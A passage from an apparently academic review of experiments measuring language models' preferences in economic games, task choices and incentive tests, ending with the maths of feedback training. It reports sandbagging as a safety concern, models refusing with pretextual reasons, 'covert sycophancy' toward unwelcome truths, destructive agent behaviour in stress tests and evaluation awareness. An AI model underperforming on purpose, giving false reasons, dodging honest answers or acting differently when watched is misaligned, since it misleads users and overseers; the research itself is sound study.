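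A language model needs a new conversation for each role it plays. Besides making the usual changes to labels and wording, the researcher should replace words like "partner" and "contribute" with neutral ones and try several cover stories. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4's choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma partly depended on the story. When the game was about friends, GPT-4 said that having no later chance to repair the friendship was a reason to cooperate, whereas a selfish player would see the lack of future consequences as a reason to defect.

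### GPT-4 and 88,595 human players

The best-known comparison with people is now dated, because it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave both models the instructions that people had received on a platform for classroom economics experiments. The 88,595 human players came from more than 50 countries and were mostly college and high school students. Each model played each role 30 times, in separate sessions and for no real money.

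GPT-4 was more generous and cooperative than most people. In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma it cooperated 91.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for GPT-3.5 and 45.1% for people. It divided the money equally in the dictator game and as proposer in the ultimatum game. Neither model ever kept everything as dictator or contributed nothing to the public good, as many people did.

As a responder, GPT-4 most often accepted as little as $1 out of $100, although in a smaller group of answers it demanded $50. By the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting $1 means that envy ($\alpha$) is below about 0.01, while splitting equally as dictator means that guilt ($\beta$) is at least 0.5. Humans show the reverse pattern, with envy stronger than guilt. GPT-4o later showed a similar combination to GPT-4.

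Mei and colleagues fitted a simpler utility function, $b$ times the player's own payoff plus $1-b$ times the partner's. The best-fitting value of $b$ was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for people, so the models acted as if they were maximising the total payoff. This doesn't explain the equal splits, because the total in a dictator game is fixed and a player with a $b$ of 0.5 is indifferent between all divisions. The researchers recognised this and also fitted a version that uses the square root of each payoff. In that version, a $b$ of 0.5 predicts an even split, and a $b$ of 0.6 predicts that the dictator keeps 69%.

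The "Turing test" in the title compares a model's choice with a random person's and counts whichever choice is more common among people as the more human one. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a second random person would. But a model that always made the most common human choice could never lose this test, even though no population of people behaves so uniformly. GPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma because most people defected.

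Small additions to the prompt also changed the results. As a responder, GPT-4 usually accepted $1 when told to act as a mathematician but demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. GPT-3.5 was more generous as a dictator when told that someone was watching or that it had to explain its choice. Any estimate of these models' envy or guilt therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it.

### Retaliation over ten rounds

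Repeated games show how a player responds to unkind treatment. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against one another, simple programs and people. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0.

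One of the programs defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after that defection. It behaved the same way under most changes to the labels, order of options, units and cover story. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the researchers told it in advance what the program would do.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish, but either trait alone could explain its behaviour against this partner. The program never retaliates, so GPT-4 earned 90 points over the last nine rounds by defecting, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving the program. Its partner earned nothing in those rounds instead of 72. A researcher could tell a grudge from greed by using a partner that copies GPT-4's previous move. Permanent defection would then earn GPT-4 fewer points than cooperation, so a greedy player should return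 to cooperation in the early rounds, while one with a grudge would not.

GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. Mei and colleagues also found that it often returned to cooperating, even when its partner kept defecting. Akata's team had the model answer with a single letter, at temperature 0, in a game with bare payoffs and neutral labels. Any of these differences, or the size of the payoffs, could explain why the two teams described the same model so differently.

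A coordination game revealed a different weakness. Both players had to choose the same option to earn anything, but one option paid GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, while the other paid GPT-4 7 and its partner 10. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated, it always chose the option that paid it more. Greed can't explain this, because GPT-4 earned an average of 5 points per round and would have earned 8.5 by taking turns. GPT-4 could predict the program's moves from round 5, and when the researchers prompted it to predict each move before choosing its own, it began to alternate. The same prompt improved coordination when GPT-4 played with people.

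Asking a model about its partner can change how it plays, so the researcher should measure beliefs in separate runs or include a comparison group that is not asked about beliefs.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models with counterparts that write out extended reasoning before answering. Each model played each game in 100 separate one-round trials. In the public goods game, four players had 100 points each and either kept them or put them all into a pot that was doubled and split equally among the four. Each contribution therefore returned only 50 points to the contributor, but everyone ended with 200 if all four contributed and with 100 if none did. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who would receive 200.

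| Model | Average share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
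| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Every reasoning model cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude still cooperated more than 90% of the time while reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the results, because a purely selfish player would give nothing in the dictator game and DeepSeek-R1 gave 28%. DeepSeek-V3 gave about half in that game but almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. It may have expected its partner to defect, but the prompts didn't include a question about its expectations.

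The cooperative choice was always "Option A", as was punishment in games where players could pay to punish someone. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96% of the time in all four two-option games, so position bias could explain much of its apparent cooperation. Position bias can't fully explain GPT-4o's choices, because it picked Option A only 13% of the time when that meant punishing a partner who had failed to give.

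Models like o1 differ from GPT-4o in their training as well as in how long they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the reasoning within GPT-4o. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when they required 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%. These results are better evidence than comparisons between models that reasoning itself affects cooperation. But in the example they give, the last of GPT-4o's five steps is to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's instructions did not include that goal, so the reasoning may have introduced it instead of working out the consequences of a goal GPT-4o already had.

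Groups with more reasoning models also earned less over ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4os earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1s earned 740. These totals appear to exclude the starting points, since four players who never contributed would already have 4,000. With the starting points included, the GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as many points as the o1 groups, rather than about five times as many. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on.

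*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used a more complicated public goods game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Before each round, players chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Average contributions ranged from 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) to 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) for non-reasoning models, and from 5.4 (o1-mini) to 12.6 for reasoning models. People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 on average.

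More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting it earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each player would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. This was partly due to punishment, which took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while GPT-4o only rewarded.

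DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens in this game but cooperated in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-shot trials. The two results needn't conflict, because the game's rewards and punishments give even a selfish player a reason to contribute. But they show that a single cooperation rate can't describe a model. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that reasoning reduced one-shot cooperation in several models from 2024 and early 2025. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a newer study with 38 games, finds differences between providers and between generations. This is another reason not to assume that all later reasoning models behave like o1.

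### Three explanations for generous play

A model may contribute to the pot because it cares about what the others earn, because its training gave it a habit of choosing whatever sounds kind or agreeable, or because it misread the payoffs. Akata and colleagues excluded several small open models because they chose the first option more than 95% of the time, whatever it was. These models would appear highly cooperative in a game where the first option is to cooperate.

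Changing the payoffs can separate these explanations. The pot doubles in Li and Shirado's four-player game. The table shows what different players should do if only the multiplier changes.

| Multiplier | Returned to the contributor per 100 points | Returned to the whole group | Selfish player | Player who values the group's total | Player who always sounds generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 | Keep | Keep | Contribute |
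| 2 | 50 | 200 | Keep | Contribute | Contribute |
| 5 | 125 | 500 | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute |

The original multiplier of 2 can't distinguish the last two players. At 0.8, contributing destroys points, so a model that still contributes isn't helping the group as a whole. The researcher can then ask it to calculate the payoffs. With a multiplier of 2 and three other contributors, the correct answers are 250 if it keeps its points and 200 if it contributes. If it gets the payoffs right at every multiplier and contributes anyway, misreading is unlikely and habit is a better explanation. If it gets them wrong, its choices are little evidence of concern for anyone.

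To measure concern, researchers have to vary what the partner gains relative to what the model gives up. A model that gives 10 points when its partner receives 30, but not when its partner receives 5, is responding to the partner's benefit. Responses to other numbers in a game aren't necessarily evidence of concern. For example, Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when players had larger endowments. But doubling all the endowments leaves the return on each contributed point unchanged, so the increase in cooperation can't reflect a better deal for the group.

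GPT-4's acceptance of $1 is similarly ambiguous. A selfish responder would accept it, but so would one who cares about the proposer, because a refusal costs the proposer $99. A model might also accept out of politeness. GPT-4's equal splits as dictator rule out pure selfishness, but they don't separate concern from politeness. To help separate them, a researcher could let GPT-4 reject the $1 without affecting the proposer's $99. A selfish model would still accept, and a merely agreeable one might too, but if GPT-4 now refused, it had probably been accepting to protect the proposer.

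Even if a trained habit counts as a preference, the distinction matters because a habit may persist after the facts that made it useful have changed. For example, an assistant that always agrees to share could be a good colleague but very bad at looking after someone else's money.

### Are people the right standard?

As with the Moral Machine, a model whose choices are closer to people's isn't necessarily better behaved. In Mei and colleagues' data, 55% of people defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. Training GPT-4 to match them would make it less cooperative. The players were also mostly students, and Mei and colleagues recommend including a wider population.

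An average is a particularly poor target when people differ. If half of dictators give 50% and the rest give nothing, a model that always gives 25% matches the average but behaves like none of them. Wadley, writing for the University of Michigan about the GPT-4 experiments, points out that the models' narrow range of preferences limits their use where human diversity matters, such as in policymaking.

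People may also want different behavior from an assistant than from one another. An agent who gives away half of a client's money without permission has failed the client, even though it would be generous to give away half of one's own. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses dictator and ultimatum games to investigate what people consider appropriate when a model acts for them. This is a more relevant standard for delegated decisions than what people do with their own money, but it still leaves out people outside the game. For example, if firms in a pricing game cooperate fully with each other, they form a cartel and their customers pay higher prices.

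## Testing whether measured preferences predict behaviour

Suppose a language model consistently ranks a malaria charity above an opera house. It might then recommend the charity to a user who asks where to donate. Given a choice between writing a leaflet for the charity and one for the opera house, it might choose the charity's leaflet and write it. If it were assigned the opera house's leaflet, it might do the job less well.

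Researchers have tested all three kinds of influence, each harder to demonstrate than the one before: whether a model acts on the values it professes, whether it chooses the same way when it has to carry out the choice, and whether its preference for an outcome changes how well it works. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain that this matters for safety because a model can't sandbag, or deliberately underperform in pursuit of its own goals, unless its preferences influence its behaviour. It matters for social alignment too. If a model's preferences made it work less well, the opera house would get a worse leaflet and have no way of knowing why.

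### Professed values and recommended actions

People often fail to act on values they sincerely hold, which psychologists call the value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) looked for this gap in language models by comparing the values they stated with the actions they chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap found in that study as substantial.

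*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models' questionnaire answers matched their choices. Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, took a 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Huang's team also collected 3,000 Reddit posts about work, money, studies, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions that expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. The models then had to pick one of four such actions, and the team counted how often they chose actions expressing each value.

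Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks. The models' correlation is weak, but it is also imprecise, because with only ten values its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.79. Testing ten models adds little precision because their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The data therefore can't show whether questionnaire scores predict choices better or worse for models than for people.

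The choices may also depend on how good the advice is. In one post, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to his new girlfriend's house without asking her. The model can tell her to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about what the parents had agreed, to focus on the boy's enjoyment, or to remind the father of the family's traditions. A model could value tradition highly and still think the meeting is a better idea. The models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's, as we would expect if the actions for some values were more sensible than those for others. To rule out this explanation, researchers could have people rate the advice and then compare only actions of similar quality.

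Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a much closer match between preferences and advice. They tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible recipients of donations. They measured each model's preferences from comparisons of every pair of recipients and from direct rankings of 36 of them, and the results of the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice correlated with the model's preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a model had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, its allocation correlated with its preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

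The pairwise result is slightly stronger than the agreement between the two measures of preference, probably because the model treats "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" as nearly the same question. The prompt also stated that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences. Even so, a user who asks which to donate to will receive the model's preference as advice.

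The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In a later task, where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, models sometimes said they were refusing because answering would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was who the recipient was.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used economic games to compare the outcomes that models' answers predicted with the outcomes of their actual play. The two differed most consistently in the models' own earnings. The comparison covered only the final round of each game, when players have no later rounds to plan for, so a long-term strategy can't explain the differences. Differences in the outcomes for partners and the environment varied with the game and the model.

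According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. The survey draws on stress tests in which models that had done well on moral questions acted destructively in fictional companies. But these tests also put the models under social pressure or gave them conflicting goals. To isolate the effect of acting, researchers would have to ask a model what it should do in the same situation, with the same pressure or conflicting goals.

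### Is a described choice a revealed preference?

Huang and colleagues call their models' choices "enacted", although no parent received the advice. Gu, Wang and Han made a similar claim in *Alignment Revisited* when they contrasted "stated" preferences with "revealed" ones. In an example that Wang and colleagues discuss, the stated preference is a model's answer to whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. For the revealed preference, the model controls a trolley heading towards five people and has to say whether it would switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, or two people in another version.

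Wang and colleagues object that this choice is also hypothetical, because the model has no reason to believe that it controls a trolley and its answer has no effect. They cite evidence that people's real choices differ systematically from their hypothetical ones. The comparison in *Alignment Revisited* can still test whether a model applies a general principle to a specific case, but not whether it would act on its answer.

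Yamin and colleagues also used hypothetical decisions, but in a form closer to real work. They gave models written medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate prompt, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. If $p$ is the model's probability, the expected costs are

$$C_{\text{diagnose}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad C_{\text{rule out}} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad C_{\text{defer}} = c_{\text{defer}}$$

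Here $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the cost of deferring. The researchers estimated the relative costs from the model's decisions and compared them with the costs it gave when asked directly.

Suppose a model rates a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. It should rule out the illness when it puts the probability of illness below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose above 50%. If it regularly rules out the illness in patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill, its decisions don't fit its ratings. If deferring is still half as bad as a false alarm, those decisions imply that a missed illness is at most about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

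Yamin's team tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on problems involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models made fairly consistent decisions, but all of them had trouble describing the costs that explained those decisions. They also had trouble adopting costs the researchers specified. The estimated costs described the decisions substantially better than the models' own accounts did.

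A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a model's description of how it weighs mistakes. But the estimates themselves assume that the model acts on the probability it reports. If it acts on a different one, the estimates will be biased. Asking for the probability in other ways produced no significant change in the results, which makes this less of a concern.

### Twenty models that had to do the work they chose

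Wang and colleagues had models act on their choices. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model saw two tasks, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and then started the task it had picked. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and separated position bias from preference in their analysis.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and putting words in alphabetical order. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 900 choices.

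A metaphor takes more text than a converted temperature, so the researchers had to separate tedium from length. For each model and task, they fitted the curve

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_2 T)}}$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter version. They averaged the curves over the same range of lengths, then subtracted the result for creative tasks from the result for tedious ones. A model that took the shorter version of tedious tasks 70% of the time and of creative tasks 45% of the time would have a gap of 0.25.

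Models generally had a positive gap, which Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion. The gap tended to be larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure isn't statistically significant in so small a group.

However, a model could choose the shorter list to avoid mistakes rather than tedium. The tedious tasks have right answers, and a list of 160 temperatures offers twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80. The researchers could test this with work that is tedious but hard to get wrong, such as copying out a list of words.

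### Leisure questions and unwelcome truths

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers picked 180 questions from the website Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 "leisure" questions, which they created by letting models write about any topic and having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that might prompt each text. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all other categories, followed by requests to explain a concept and troubleshooting. All 20 models avoided requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements.

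The researchers then had models label a larger set of 514 questions for 15 features and estimated how each feature affected the choice. They report the effects in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, which convert directly into probabilities. The last column compares a question that has the feature with an otherwise similar one that doesn't.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often the models would choose it |
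|---|---|---|
| A good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call it "covert sycophancy" when models avoid unwelcome truths. Earlier chatbots flattered their users, but these models seem to prefer not to answer. If they also did this in ordinary use, it would harm the people who most need an honest answer, such as someone about to put her savings into a hopeless business.

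But a user normally asks one question at a time, so the model can't choose a more pleasant one. The experiment doesn't show whether it would refuse to answer the user's question, soften the truth or reply frankly. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between the 20 models that applied them was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimated effects also changed when the most common label for each question replaced each model's own, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.64.

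### Occupational tasks and consistency

The last set of choices involved 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work from 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work was the most popular, and real estate was the least. Models agreed less about this work than about questions. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.53 for sectors of the economy and 0.79 for categories of question.

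To save money, the researchers cut off the GDPval answers after 300 tokens. The models weren't told about this limit before they chose, so they had reason to expect to do the whole task. But the limit left room for very little of the work, so we can't tell whether they would have finished it.

More capable models were also more consistent, in that their preferences formed fewer cycles. For Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 without the models that had the strongest position bias. For occupational tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

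Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Using those results is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave when the options come in a fixed order. They give weaker support to the idea that capable models have better-defined values, since the order of the options may just affect those models less.

### What enactment adds, and what it leaves open

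These experiments are the broadest evidence so far on enacted choices, but Wang and colleagues don't report an important control condition, in which the same models choose between the same tasks and then stop. We therefore know what the models chose when they had to do the work, but not whether having to do it changed their choices. Adding the control would take little compute, because the model only has to write one letter.

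The researchers compare their design to experiments in which people's choices determine what they receive, which gives people a reason to choose truthfully. Economists can assume that their participants want money, but it is much less clear whether a model has any reason to avoid sorting 160 words, so having to do the task may not give it the same incentive to choose truthfully.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. The models may be responding to some other feature that correlates with the categories, and output length is an imperfect measure of effort. All the material is in English, and the study has no human results for comparison. Wang and colleagues also didn't test any models before fine-tuning, so they can't tell which stage of training produced a preference.

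That makes it hard to assess their claim that many of the preferences are "emergent", meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Developers want models that will do tedious work, for example, so an aversion to it would count as emergent. But a model could have learned that aversion from the many complaints about boring jobs in pre-training text, and fine-tuning may not have removed it.

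The team also gave the models free time without a menu of options. When the models could write about anything, another model classified 336 of their 400 essays as contemplative. Their activities varied more when they had access to a terminal and the web. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These sessions avoid the problems of a forced choice, but the researchers limited each to ten turns, and a model's idea of what an AI should do with free time may influence what it does.

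Developers have started to run task-preference tests too. Anthropic reports them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the capabilities and risks of new models. Wang and colleagues cite the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The tests cover five features of a task: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency. They include only Claude models, so they can't show whether other developers' models share a preference. They are most useful for comparing versions. If a new version avoided difficult tasks more than the last one did, Anthropic could check whether it also performed worse on them.

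### Does a model work harder for an outcome it prefers?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferred outcomes motivate better work. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of people or animals saved. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

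Each model then entered writing competitions in which, according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompt had two versions that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. The model had to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract or a technical incident report, or translate a passage from Chinese. Three other models judged the entries in pairs, comparing each pair in both orders, without seeing the promised outcome.

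The researchers ran other comparisons to check that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the entry written under the first condition.

| Comparison | Share won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
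| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promised outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort helped in 25 of them. The appeal improved the models' work, so the null result isn't due to models already working as hard as they could. The promised outcome still made no reliable difference when the gaps in utility were larger, or when the models could reason before writing their essays. The researchers also tried tasks with objectively correct answers. On a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% when promised a high-utility outcome, 59.5% when promised a low-utility one and 57.3% with no incentive.

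The judges couldn't pick a winner in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes, and the 51.2% excludes these ties. If each tie counted as half a win, the figure would be about 50.6%. The appeal for effort also made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, and judges tended to favour longer reports, so part of its measured effect may be due to the added length.

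Slama and colleagues looked for the same effect with a more ordinary promise. They told models that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient, then asked yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to be more accurate for recipients it preferred less, and the other two showed no clear pattern.

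They found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, but this test was much less sensitive. It covered 53 general research tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges, each with five favoured and five disfavoured recipients and five attempts per recipient. If models succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between favoured and disfavoured recipients is roughly 4 percentage points for the research tasks and 7 for the cybersecurity ones, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.6 points.

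### No motive, or no faith in the promise?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured don't act as incentives, and that seemingly misaligned ones therefore aren't necessarily a safety concern. But they didn't test whether the models believed that good work would bring the promised outcomes. A human translator would be sceptical if someone told her that a good translation could save 1,000 people from a terminal illness. A reader of *do llms have desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, commented that it is hard to keep an essay task realistic when lives are at stake. The reply was that the design strikes a good balance between realism and giving away what the researchers want to see.

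In the same kind of competition, models wrote worse entries when a win would fund something harmful, so they don't simply ignore what the sponsor will pay for. This is some evidence that they at least partly believe the sponsor will pay. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, and a model could react to harmful words in a prompt whether or not it expects the sponsor to pay. We would then learn little from the result about how it treats a promise to do good.

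Slama's experiment also counts against disbelief as the whole explanation. People do donate their winnings, but the effect on accuracy was tiny at most. However, a yes-or-no question about a short passage leaves little room for extra effort, and the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

A model could also believe the promise, prefer one outcome and still do equally good work for both, just as a professional translator doesn't write worse sentences for clients whose politics she dislikes. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have this effect by creating a strong pressure to do well that outweighs any preference. This would be good for social alignment, because people would get equally good help regardless of whom the model favours. The researchers warn, though, that preferences could still emerge in ambiguous situations or in models with weaker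 training of this kind.

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask the model in separate runs how likely the sponsor is to pay, then check whether incentives work better when the model considers the promise credible. She could also offer a reward she can deliver, such as letting the model choose its next task from those in Wang's experiment if its writing is good enough. The conversation could include earlier rounds in which she kept her word. If the model worked no harder to earn a leisure question than to earn a list of 160 temperatures, disbelief would be a poor explanation.

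Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Zhou and Ackerman's: a model's ranking of outcomes in forced choices doesn't predict how hard it will work when promised one of them. This is enough to reject the assumption that outcomes with high utility are automatically goals, but it doesn't rule out that models have other preferences that motivate them.

### When the model suspects a test

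Evaluation awareness can distort all these results by making the gap between a model's stated values and its actions look larger or smaller than it is. A model that recognises a values questionnaire as a test may give the answers people admire. If it doesn't recognise the scenarios that follow as a test, the researcher will find a gap that is partly due to the model recognising one test and not the other. If it recognises both, it may give admirable answers throughout, and the gap will disappear even though its ordinary behaviour hasn't changed.

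A model that has to do the task it chooses may still pick the one it predicts a researcher would approve of. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a problem for their study than for most evaluations, because the choices have consequences and few of them have an obvious right answer. This is convincing for a choice between 80 and 160 Roman numerals, but less so for obscene questions, where the approved choice is easy to guess. The model is also asked which question it would "prefer to answer", so it might choose contemplative questions because it predicts that an AI with preferences would.

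If a model suspects that the competition in an incentive test isn't real, this would tend to hide an effect. Suppose a preferred outcome raises the model's win rate to 60% when it believes the competition is real, but it believes this in only one comparison in five and ignores the prize in the rest. Its overall win rate would be 52%, which is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's results. A researcher would need about 200 decided comparisons to have a good chance of detecting a 60% win rate, but about 4,900 to detect one of 52%, which is more than the 3,865 that Zhou and Ackerman had.

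Few measurements could replace the invented figure of one in five. Salecha and colleagues found a rate of more than 90%, but they tested old models with a personality questionnaire, which is easy to recognise as a test. For more recent models, Wang and colleagues cite research from 2025, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and others, as evidence that evaluation awareness is high, but they give no rate for their own tasks. Slama and colleagues also list evaluation awareness as a limitation and say its effect on their results is unclear. Awareness depends on both the model and the prompt, so it isn't safe to apply a rate from one experiment to another.

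Researchers can reduce the problem through experimental design. Slama and colleagues measured preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, so that a model couldn't match its advice to a ranking it had just given. Zhou and Ackerman changed only the promised outcome between prompts. If suspicion changes the quality of both entries equally, it cancels out of the comparison, although it can still weaken the effect of the promise.

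Researchers can also make a test harder to recognise by using tasks that look like ordinary requests and leaving out words such as "prefer". After the main experiment, they can show the model the same prompts in new conversations and ask how likely each is to be a test. Asking beforehand would suggest to the model that it is being tested. They can then report whether the results differ between the prompts the model rates as likely tests and the rest. The prompts rated as likely tests may differ in other ways, such as having stranger outcomes, so researchers should deliberately vary how realistic the prompts are while keeping the outcomes the same.

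The most realistic evidence would come from requests that users have already made. With permission to use past conversations, a developer could replay a request for a leaflet and change only the organisation's name, for example from a malaria charity to an opera house. Blind judges could then compare the quality of the two leaflets. The request would give little sign of being a test, and any difference in quality might also affect ordinary users.

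## Learning what people want from AI systems

Developers who can measure a model's preferences still have to decide what those preferences should be. For social alignment, that depends on what people want from AI systems and on what should happen when people disagree. Developers mostly learn what people want by showing raters two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They then train the model on these choices, so misinterpreting them can affect everyone who uses it.

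### Feedback training fits a model of choice

Developers usually fit the reward model, the part of feedback training that predicts raters' comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry formula, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*. The reward for an answer is therefore its utility to the raters. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

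Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi$ is the model after it. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer with probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the softmax rule with $\beta$ as the temperature, except that answers the original model favoured keep a head start.

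The procedure gives each answer to a request a single reward, so it treats all raters as having the same preferences and treats their disagreements as random. It also assumes that raters would make the same choice next month and that a quick comparison is enough to show what they want.

### When 60% want blunt answers and 40% want gentle ones

Suppose people ask a model what it thinks of their business plans, and 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer while 40% always prefer a gentle one. With enough comparisons, the reward model scores blunt answers higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It then predicts that each rater will choose the blunt answer 60% of the time, when in fact each rater chooses it either always or never.

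The table shows how often the fully trained model would be blunt, depending on the penalty and on how blunt it was to begin with.

| Penalty β | Started at 50% blunt | Started at 1% blunt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 97% |

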